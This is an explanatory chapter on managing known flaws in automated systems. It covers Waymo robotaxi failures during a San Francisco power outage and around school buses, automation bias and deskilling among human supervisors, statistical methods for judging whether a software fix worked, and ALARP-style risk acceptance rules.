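When a system detects trouble and cannot continue, it needs to enter its *minimal risk condition*, the safest state it can reach. A radiation machine can turn its beam off, and a car can usually pull over and stop.

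An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, which may take hours over an ocean. Its designers therefore include backup systems that let it continue with fewer functions. A patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator may die within minutes if it shuts down, so a failing ventilator needs to sound an alarm and, if possible, continue with a simple breathing pattern until staff can take over.

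A car that stops for safety still needs a good place to stop. The journalist's Waymo in Atlanta first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church parking lot. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.

### The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

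Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute and usually receive 20, so each car gets an answer almost at once. If an outage raises requests to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Fewer cars may have been involved, since one car can stop several times. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that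 had caused the outage.

Waymo later told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. A patient could die if an ambulance is delayed by 40 minutes, even if three cases is a small number.

Waiting for confirmation was a cautious response for each car. A single stopped car causes a short line of traffic, but hundreds can block a city's emergency routes and trap each other. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately.

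The outage also caused several problems at once. It switched off the traffic lights, so many cars needed help at the same moment, and it knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Without a connection, a car cannot get help from remote staff. Waymo blames the backlog, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed.

Waymo has since changed its system to tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that the cars can cross at dark signals without asking for confirmation. This removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a human check that Waymo had added as a precaution when its service was new. The change is an improvement only if the cars can judge these intersections well enough by themselves. The 7,000 crossings are somewhat reassuring, but the figure does not distinguish crossings that remote staff had confirmed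 from those the cars made on their own.

The change addresses power outages, but other events can stop many cars at once. On July 4, 2026, robotaxis stalled in the crowds around San Francisco's fireworks. Some reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic. Removing some of the cars took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. An earthquake could combine crowds, dark traffic lights and lost connections. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Insurance Journal that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

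### Warnings

A warning leaves the flaw and the rest of the system unchanged, so it helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the time and ability to act on it. "Do not use this program on images from portable X-ray machines" tells hospital staff when the program fails and what to do, which a general instruction to use caution does not.

People who are warned about a flaw may depend on a system that the flaw has disrupted. By December 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. But during the outage, the surge in requests also delayed answers on the company's hotline for first responders. SFCTA reports that city officials called Waymo's response times unacceptably slow, with one response taking almost an hour.

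A company can often issue a warning within a day, long before it can add a guard or a new sensor. It makes sense to issue the warning at once, as long as it does not become a reason to delay stronger measures.

### What organizations do after an incident

Popchanovska and colleagues studied which measures organizations adopt in practice. They started from a list of 23 kinds of measures that other researchers had compiled from 13 published frameworks, then used a language model to find responses in their collection of news articles. About 71% of the articles described a response, and the model assigned up to five labels to each of these.

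About 40% of the labels fell into nine kinds of response missing from the original list, including withdrawing a feature, pausing use in a region, investigating the incident, paying compensation and going to court. The paper calls this a 67% expansion, but that figure compares the number of labels in the new categories with the number in the original ones, so it does not mean that organizations used 67% more kinds of measures.

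The results suggest that published frameworks pay too little attention to withdrawal and restriction, two common responses to real incidents. In one case, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after a mistake that cost the airline $482 in refunds. But many of the incidents involved fabricated legal citations or disturbing videos rather than physical danger. News articles are also more likely to mention a suspended service than a new guard inside a machine. Some of the labels also cover lawsuits and prosecutions, which others bring against the organization.

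The taxonomy does not show which measures work. Popchanovska and colleagues call it "primarily descriptive and evaluative", and they did not track whether the same failures happened again. Waymo's restriction after the San Antonio flood would count as a response in such a study, even though one of its cars got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta a month later.

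## Can a human supervisor make up for a known flaw?

Organizations that keep a flawed system in service often rely on a person to watch it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA counted on pilots to counteract MCAS. Tesla counts on its customers to watch the road, and hospitals count on doctors to check what a model has written. The supervisor has to notice the failure, understand it and act before anyone gets hurt, and she can fail at any step. Someone who notices 80% of failures, understands 80% of those and acts in time on 80% of the ones she understands will prevent harm from only about half of all failures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%).

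### Watching a machine that usually works

People become less watchful when they supervise a machine that usually works, which psychologists call *automation complacency*. In *Ironies of Automation*, a study of industrial plants and aircraft with conventional controls, Bainbridge (1983) noted that designers who distrust human operators still leave them the tasks that nobody could automate, including spotting the automation's own failures. Earlier experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms have to do this watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators log readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

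The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, had people drive on real roads for a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which helps to steer and keeps a distance from the car ahead (*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*). By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

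A later IIHS study, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, followed three more groups of Volvo drivers. Pilot Assist was linked to more distraction in all three groups, and one group was distracted more than 30% of the time it used the system.

IIHS also had 14 people who had never used partial automation drive a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles, the car issued 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles, according to EVMagz. Most drivers responded within three seconds, but the number of reminders rose each week. The drivers seem to have learned how to respond to the reminders rather than how to stay attentive.

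These studies measured attention, not crashes, and drivers may have looked away mainly when the road was empty. That would make the distraction less dangerous on average, but it would do little to protect against a flaw that can appear when the road seems easy.

### Accepting wrong advice

A radiologist who checks a program's answer is already looking at the right image, but may still accept a wrong answer. The tendency to favor a machine's suggestions is called *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

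| Radiologists | Correct ratings after correct advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. A wrong rating may be only one step off on the scale, so it does not always mean a missed cancer. The figures do not show how well the radiologists would have done alone, because they received a suggestion for every mammogram.

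A pilot study published in July 2026 did make that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined a set of mammograms first without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program. The 60 cases in the analysis included 14 cancers that the program had missed. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers without the program and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers scrutinized the images slightly less when they used the program.

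A hospital that knows its program misses certain cancers can badly overestimate its protection if it assumes that radiologists will catch them as often as they would without the program. The hospital would expect radiologists to find 71 of 100 such cancers, but at the pilot's rates they would find only 39. The study was small, and its program was wrong on nearly half of the cases, far more often than in ordinary practice. A program that is usually right might cause less harm overall, but radiologists might also trust it more.

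### Does the supervisor keep the necessary skills?

A supervisor who has to take over from a machine needs skills she hasn't been using while it did the work. Bainbridge warned that these skills fade without practice, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time an emergency comes. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

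*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The centers used the AI only on some days, and the researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who averaged almost 28 years of experience, found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

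The study did not assign doctors randomly to work with or without AI, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended a screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Zhou (2025) also points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

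With the AI switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is still below the rate before they had AI. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain this figure either. The difference could be due to chance, but the patients or the working conditions may also have changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with a polyp of at least five millimeters:

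| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly from the first period to the last. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, so the study could have missed a small effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline over three years in doctors' performance without AI at a single center in Japan. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period.

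The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, asks whether the Polish doctors had merely changed their habits, since three months is a short time to lose skills built over decades. Even a temporary decline would matter to a hospital that had to switch off a flawed program suddenly, because its doctors would have to work alone while their skills were at their weakest. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

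### How long does it take to take over?

In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control of an automated car at 70 mph. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, or about 200 feet to half a mile at that speed. The requests were not urgent, so the slowest drivers may have been in no hurry. But even a driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds may not yet know which way to steer.

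Supervisors often get much less warning than this. Uber's test car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg. In some of the low-visibility crashes with Tesla's FSD, the car gave no alert until just before impact. Takeover experiments also rely on the car alerting the driver, which it cannot do if its software has not detected the problem. The driver then has to notice the danger without help. In 50 of the 109 Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA could make an estimate, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard for less than five seconds before the crash.

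A supervisor also needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone has only a moment to do this. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

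### The school bus in Austin

A supervisor can also make a mistake when there is time to think. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

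Another vehicle passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published the report.

The car had behaved correctly until it received the agent's answer. The agent may have misread the image or inferred from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading, but the preliminary report does not describe what the agent saw. Waymo had recalled its cars the month before over a software fault that could make them pass stopped school buses, so a human check should have been especially valuable here.

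Waymo could make such an error less likely by having the car wait as long as its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, even if the agent tells it to go. Some cars would then get stuck behind objects they had mistaken for stop arms, but a second agent could review those cases. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars. They would have seen the bus directly, and Waymo could have used them only during the hours when school buses run. However, Uber's test operator also had a direct view of the road but was watching her phone.

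### When supervision works

Supervision is more promising when the person has several minutes to act. Bainbridge thought operators could shut down a plant by hand if it could safely keep running for that long while they worked out what was happening. Remote staff can also help when they have this much time. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The agent did not prevent the collision, but had time to help because the car had already stopped.

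The supervisor also needs information that does not come from the system she is checking. Bainbridge supported wiring the most important displays directly to the plant's instruments, so that operators could still read them if the computer failed. FirstEnergy's operators lacked an adequate check of this kind when their alarm program stopped working in 2003. Radiologists could record their own reading before they see the program's. This would take longer, and the mammography pilot did not test it, but the absence of a flag from the program would not influence their first reading.

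Operators can practise more easily for a known flaw than for an unknown one. Bainbridge recommended that they control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was not possible, train on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, but operators can use one to prepare for a fault that engineers have already described, such as repeated MCAS activations, which were known about after the Lion Air crash.

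Alarms have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously, which is a problem for a program like Epic's sepsis model, whose alerts are mostly false. But an operator who almost never gets an alarm gets little practice in responding to one. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

The mammography pilot shows that people can catch some failures. The AI program raised false alarms on 14 cases without cancer. The median reader correctly dismissed 39% of these cases with the program's help, compared with 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, the program marked three suspicious areas. Only two of the ten readers marked anything for follow-up, down from six when they had worked without the program.

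Readers can check a false alarm and reject it because the program marks a particular spot, but they have no reason to look again when it misses a cancer. The researchers therefore suggest that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers. They would not want the program to mark many more areas, though, because readers spent 34 seconds on images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on images with none. This extra time limits how far manufacturers can reduce missed cancers by accepting more false alarms, which readers can catch.

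### Does the supervisor mainly absorb the blame?

Some critics argue that a nominal supervisor protects the company more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

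The Tempe crash lends this some support, because prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. After the Austin incident, a headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet attributed the car's illegal pass to human error, although the NTSB had named no cause. If Waymo accepted that explanation, it could retrain the agent and leave the car's software alone.

Fear of blame can also make supervisors less willing to intervene. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence, told Science Media Centre España that a doctor who overrules an AI program and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. Agreeing with the program may feel safer. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch the program's errors therefore has to protect those who disagree with it for good reasons, even when the program turns out to be right.

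Human supervisors sometimes deserve some of the blame. Uber's operator could perhaps have prevented the death in Tempe if she had been watching the road, although Uber's weak oversight had made her inattention more likely. It is fair to hold a supervisor responsible if a trained and attentive person in the same position, with the same information, would probably have prevented the harm. A company can test this beforehand by showing ordinary supervisors recorded or simulated examples of the flaw and counting how many they catch in time. If they catch few, the company has given them a task they cannot do.

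## How can anyone tell whether a fix has worked?

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin even though Waymo had already updated the car's software to prevent this. A remote agent's wrong answer led to that violation, but other Waymo cars had passed school buses in the weeks before. More than a year after the update, it is still unclear from the public record how well the update worked.

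### The school bus recall

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature began to cause trouble when a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car waiting for a stopped school bus could then treat itself as being in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

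On September 22, Waymo's monitoring detected the first event that the company later traced to this flaw. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on October 17 because of a media report about the incident. Waymo's engineers identified the flaw that month, and on October 30 a company committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received it in stages between November 5 and November 17.

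Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a November 20 letter from the city's school district, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. In one, the Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days after that letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving during those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

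Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service at those hours because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall it filed on December 10 covered 3,067 vehicles that already had the repair. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the flaw.

The violations continued. On December 19 a Waymo car slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. On January 23 the NTSB opened an investigation into the January 12 incident and the other Austin incidents.

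On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

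### Why counts before and after an update mislead

It sounds damning that most of the incidents came after the repair, but the two periods differ greatly in length. The first event that Waymo traced to the flaw happened eight weeks before the company finished the update, whereas NHTSA opened its query almost a year afterwards. These invented figures show how a repair can work quite well even though most violations come after it:

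| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 9 | 36 |
| Encounters with stopped school buses per week | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Violations | 18 | 36 |
| Violations per 10,000 encounters | 10 | 2.5 |

Two thirds of these violations come after the repair, but the rate per encounter has fallen by three quarters. To calculate the real rates, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars encounter stopped school buses, which it requested in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The public has only a statement by Waymo's safety chief, quoted in Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software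 Fix* (2026).

The Austin figures are more useful because the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. It counted another five violations between November 20 and mid-January, a period of about five school weeks once the Thanksgiving and winter holidays are excluded. The rate therefore fell from 1.5 violations a week to about one. At the old rate, the district would have expected seven or eight violations in that time, but there was about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer. These early figures are consistent with either a repair that helped somewhat or one that did nothing.

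They also look different from NHTSA's. At most ten of Austin's 24 violations could have happened after November 17, so NHTSA's majority presumably includes incidents from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records. If Waymo has received no citations since March, as it says, the later incidents must either have happened mostly before then or not have led to citations.

Changes in reporting can also affect the count, as with the injury reports about TruDi. Where school buses have no cameras, a violation may go unrecorded unless somebody complains, and people probably watched Waymo's cars more closely after the Austin videos were in the news. In Atlanta, the school district urged bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop. That may protect children, but it wouldn't mean the software had improved.

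Judging the fix also requires knowing which software each car was running. Waymo wrote to Austin on November 5 that updates were in place, but some of its cars did not have the repair until November 17, so a car that passed a bus on November 10 may still have had the old version. NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact version in every incident. The release with the repair also changed other parts of how the cars behave around school buses, and Waymo says it has made improvements since. A later drop in violations would therefore not show which change had worked.

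Companies also tend to issue repairs after an unusually bad month. If a fleet averages two violations a month but has six in October, its owner will probably update the software in November. The number will then probably fall back toward two, even if the update does nothing.

Finally, a repair may work as intended while violations continue for other reasons. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The flaw covered by the recall first appeared in the August release, so any earlier violation must have had another cause. The remote agent's mistake in January was yet another kind of failure. Waymo's engineers might truthfully report that cars no longer drive off to avoid blocking a bus, but parents want to know whether the cars still pass school buses for any reason.

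Waymo also says that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, but even if they do, that would not show that the repair had worked. Nobody can tell which group is worse without knowing how often each encounters a school bus. Drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's buses a little over 7,000 times a year. Waymo's cars account for a tiny share of those violations, but they are also a small share of the traffic.

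### How many clean weeks are enough?

Suppose a car fails in each encounter with probability p, and the encounters are independent. The chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n encounters without a failure, therefore,

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. For an invented fleet with 2,000 encounters a week, like the one in the earlier exposure calculation, the rule gives:

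| Encounters without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About ten days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 weeks |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 150 weeks |

To support a claim that its cars fail less than once in 100,000 encounters, the company needs almost three years without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about four and a half years in total. Strictly speaking, each new software release also restarts the count, because it may change the behavior in question. For example, a new release introduced Waymo's school bus flaw.

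Showing that a repair reduced failures can be much quicker than showing that failures are now very rare. If the old software failed once in 1,000 encounters, ten days without a failure are good evidence of improvement. This is why Waymo's statement about citations is useful. Austin had about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, and at its old rate it would have recorded about 30 violations in that time. If it recorded none, while its cameras kept running and Waymo's cars encountered as many buses as before, luck cannot plausibly explain the change.

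The same statement is much weaker evidence that violations have become extremely rare. If Waymo's cars encountered 2,000 stopped buses a week nationwide and every violation led to a citation, 20 weeks without a citation would support a violation rate below about one in 13,000 encounters. If cameras covered only a third of those encounters, the upper limit would be about one in 4,400.

For deaths, the numbers are far larger. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organization, started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

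3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A fleet that covers two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would need about 2.6 years, so large fleets have made the task less hopeless. But to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet would need 11 billion miles, which would take Waymo more than a century at that pace.

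Injuries are common enough to count much sooner. When The Independent asked about the school buses, Waymo answered that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That may be true, but it is little evidence of whether the school bus repair worked. Encounters with stopped buses are such a tiny part of all driving that a fleet could handle them badly and still have an excellent average.

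### Replaying the old failures

Engineers usually start by testing a repair on failures they have already recorded, rather than wait three years to learn whether it works. In a *regression test*, they feed the sensor data from an old failure into the new software and check what the car would now do. They repeat the test with every later release in case the flaw comes back.

A recording can test one decision well, but it doesn't change in response to what the new software does. Suppose the car running the old software waited four seconds and then drove past the bus. From the fifth second on, the recording shows the street from a moving car. If the new software would have kept waiting, it is now receiving images it would never have seen.

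Passing all the old cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose engineers have recordings of the 12 violations for which Waymo received citations, and the new software handles all of them correctly. For so few cases the exact upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%,

so the software could still fail in about one similar encounter in five. Even this is too favorable, because the rule assumes that the cases are a random sample of new encounters. The engineers designed the repair with these very cases in mind, so the test is like an exam whose questions the students have already seen. They can avoid this by setting some recordings aside until the repair is finished, but a company with only 12 cases may feel that it needs them all.

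The class of failure is also wider than the recorded examples. A car may approach a bus from behind, from the front or, as in Atlanta, from a side street. A truck may hide the stop arm, or low sun may wash out the lights. A model retrained on 12 recordings may learn a shortcut that works only in those scenes.

Waymo's repair had a better chance of covering new situations because it changed the car's priorities, so that clearing the way was no longer supposed to rank above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing. But this helps only if the car detects the flashing lights. On January 12 the car's software was uncertain whether the lights were flashing and sent the question to a remote agent, so changing the car's priorities alone could not have prevented the violation.

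### Simulation

In a simulator, engineers can create encounters that nobody has recorded. Ten models of bus, ten kinds of light, ten road layouts and ten traffic patterns give 10,000 combinations, and engineers can test them all without endangering a child. Unlike recorded traffic, simulated traffic also reacts when the car behaves differently. Simulation is therefore useful for finding where a repair stops working and whether it causes new problems, such as cars that no longer pass an empty parked bus.

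If the software passes a million simulated encounters, the rule of three shows that it fails less than about three times in a million, but only in the simulator. If some real buses flash their lights in a pattern that the simulator lacks, ten million more runs will not reveal the problem.

Engineers can check a simulator by running the old software in it. If the old version does not pass stopped buses in the simulator about as often as it did on the road, the simulator is missing something, and a clean result for the new version is weak evidence that the fix works. A simulation of the driving software alone would also leave out the remote staff, whose answers can cause a violation.

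In early December 2025, Waymo and the Austin school district spent four hours in a parking lot collecting what Waymo called data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The data may still have been useful, since Waymo may not yet have built it into its software. But a four-hour session with seven buses could not have shown that the flaw was gone.

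### Running new software without control of the car

Engineers can also test new software on real streets in *shadow mode*. The new version receives live sensor data and computes what it would do, while the old version or a human driver controls the car. The engineers then review the moments when the two disagreed. If the new version would have stayed behind a bus that the old one passed, that is evidence that the repair works. The review may also show that the new version would often have braked for parked buses, which the engineers can correct before it controls a car.

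Shadow mode exposes the new software to strange scenes that a simulator's makers did not think of. It cannot show what would have happened next, such as whether the driver behind would have reacted in time if the new software had braked. It also misses cases where both versions make the same mistake, because they don't disagree. To find those, engineers need an independent record, such as video from the cameras on Austin's buses.

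Rare failures remain rare in shadow mode, so the rule of three still applies. At 2,000 encounters a week, it would take 150 weeks without a failure to support a rate below one in 100,000. If the old software is driving during the test, the cars still have the flaw. A company that knows its cars pass school buses can hardly justify months of shadow testing unless it also keeps them away from school buses or puts human drivers in charge.

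### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a company installs the new software on a few cars first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Unlike the other methods, this shows what happens when the software controls cars in real traffic, and it limits the damage if the update is bad. But the first stage can catch only frequent failures. If the invented fleet updates 5% of its cars for a week, they will have about 100 encounters, and a week without failures is evidence only that the failure rate is below 3%.

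A company that releases a fix in stages can learn more by choosing the first cars at random. It can then compare cars with the new and old software in the same weeks, on the same streets and under the same cameras, which removes most of the problems with before-and-after counts. Suppose the old software fails once in 500 encounters and the company updates half the fleet for four weeks. Each half has about 4,000 encounters, so the cars with the old software should have about eight failures. If the update made no difference, the chance of seeing no failures in the updated cars would be about one in 3,000.

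The drawback is that half the fleet keeps a known flaw for a month and probably passes about eight more school buses. That might be acceptable for a flaw that only delays passengers, but when children are crossing the road, a quick release to every car is easier to defend, even though it yields poorer evidence. Waymo's release took 12 days, and Austin recorded too few violations in that time to compare the two versions.

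A company can also restrict the system while it installs the repair, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways in June 2026. But Waymo kept driving around school buses throughout the repair of that flaw. The Austin school district wanted it to stop during hours that included both rush hours, which would have been expensive. Stopping would also have prevented Waymo from collecting evidence from real encounters, unless it had kept driving at those hours with a safety driver in each car. Still, the district was asking for protection during the period when nobody could yet know whether the repair worked.

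Before a release, the company should also decide which result will make it withdraw the update. Otherwise, its staff may find a separate excuse for each new failure. Suppose the owner of the invented fleet decides to restrict its cars again if they pass two school buses in the first 10,000 encounters, which take five weeks. If the updated software fails once in 100,000 encounters, there is about a 0.5% chance that the owner will restrict the cars by mistake. If the software still fails once in 1,000, the chance that the owner will restrict them is more than 99.9%.

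## How much known risk may remain in a system that stays in service?

Almost every system in use carries some known risk. For example, a company that plans to restrict its cars after two violations in 10,000 encounters has decided to accept one. Engineers and regulators have several rules for judging how much risk is acceptable. These rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same flaw, because some involve comparing the system with a better version of itself and others with whatever it replaces.

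### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, anyone whose work creates a risk must make that risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 judgment quoted in *ALARP "at a glance"*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's regulator for safety at work. The owner of a coal mine, for example, has to weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are grossly out of proportion to the risk.

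HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* adds numerical limits for the risk of death:

| One person's risk of death per year | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom somebody imposes the risk | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
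| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE describes the figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries keep risks well below them. Most decisions therefore concern the middle range, where HSE expects companies to follow their industry's established good practice, whatever their own risk estimates are. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for chemical sites, also has the operator answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" These are good questions to ask about a known flaw because they make the company justify leaving it in place, whereas before Challenger's last launch the engineers had to justify a delay.

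There is no fixed formula for "grossly out of proportion", but HSE reports some rules of thumb. Under these, a company should be willing to spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers. To protect members of the public, it should be willing to spend up to twice the value if the risk is low and up to ten times if it is high.

### At least as good as the existing system

French railway engineers use a different rule, called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Similarly, an ethics commission appointed by the German government said in 2017 that authorities should license automated driving systems only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers.

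A requirement that covers only overall safety can let known flaws remain. A new train may have worse doors than the old one if better brakes more than make up for them. As long as the train is safe enough overall, nobody has to repair the doors, even if the repair is cheap.

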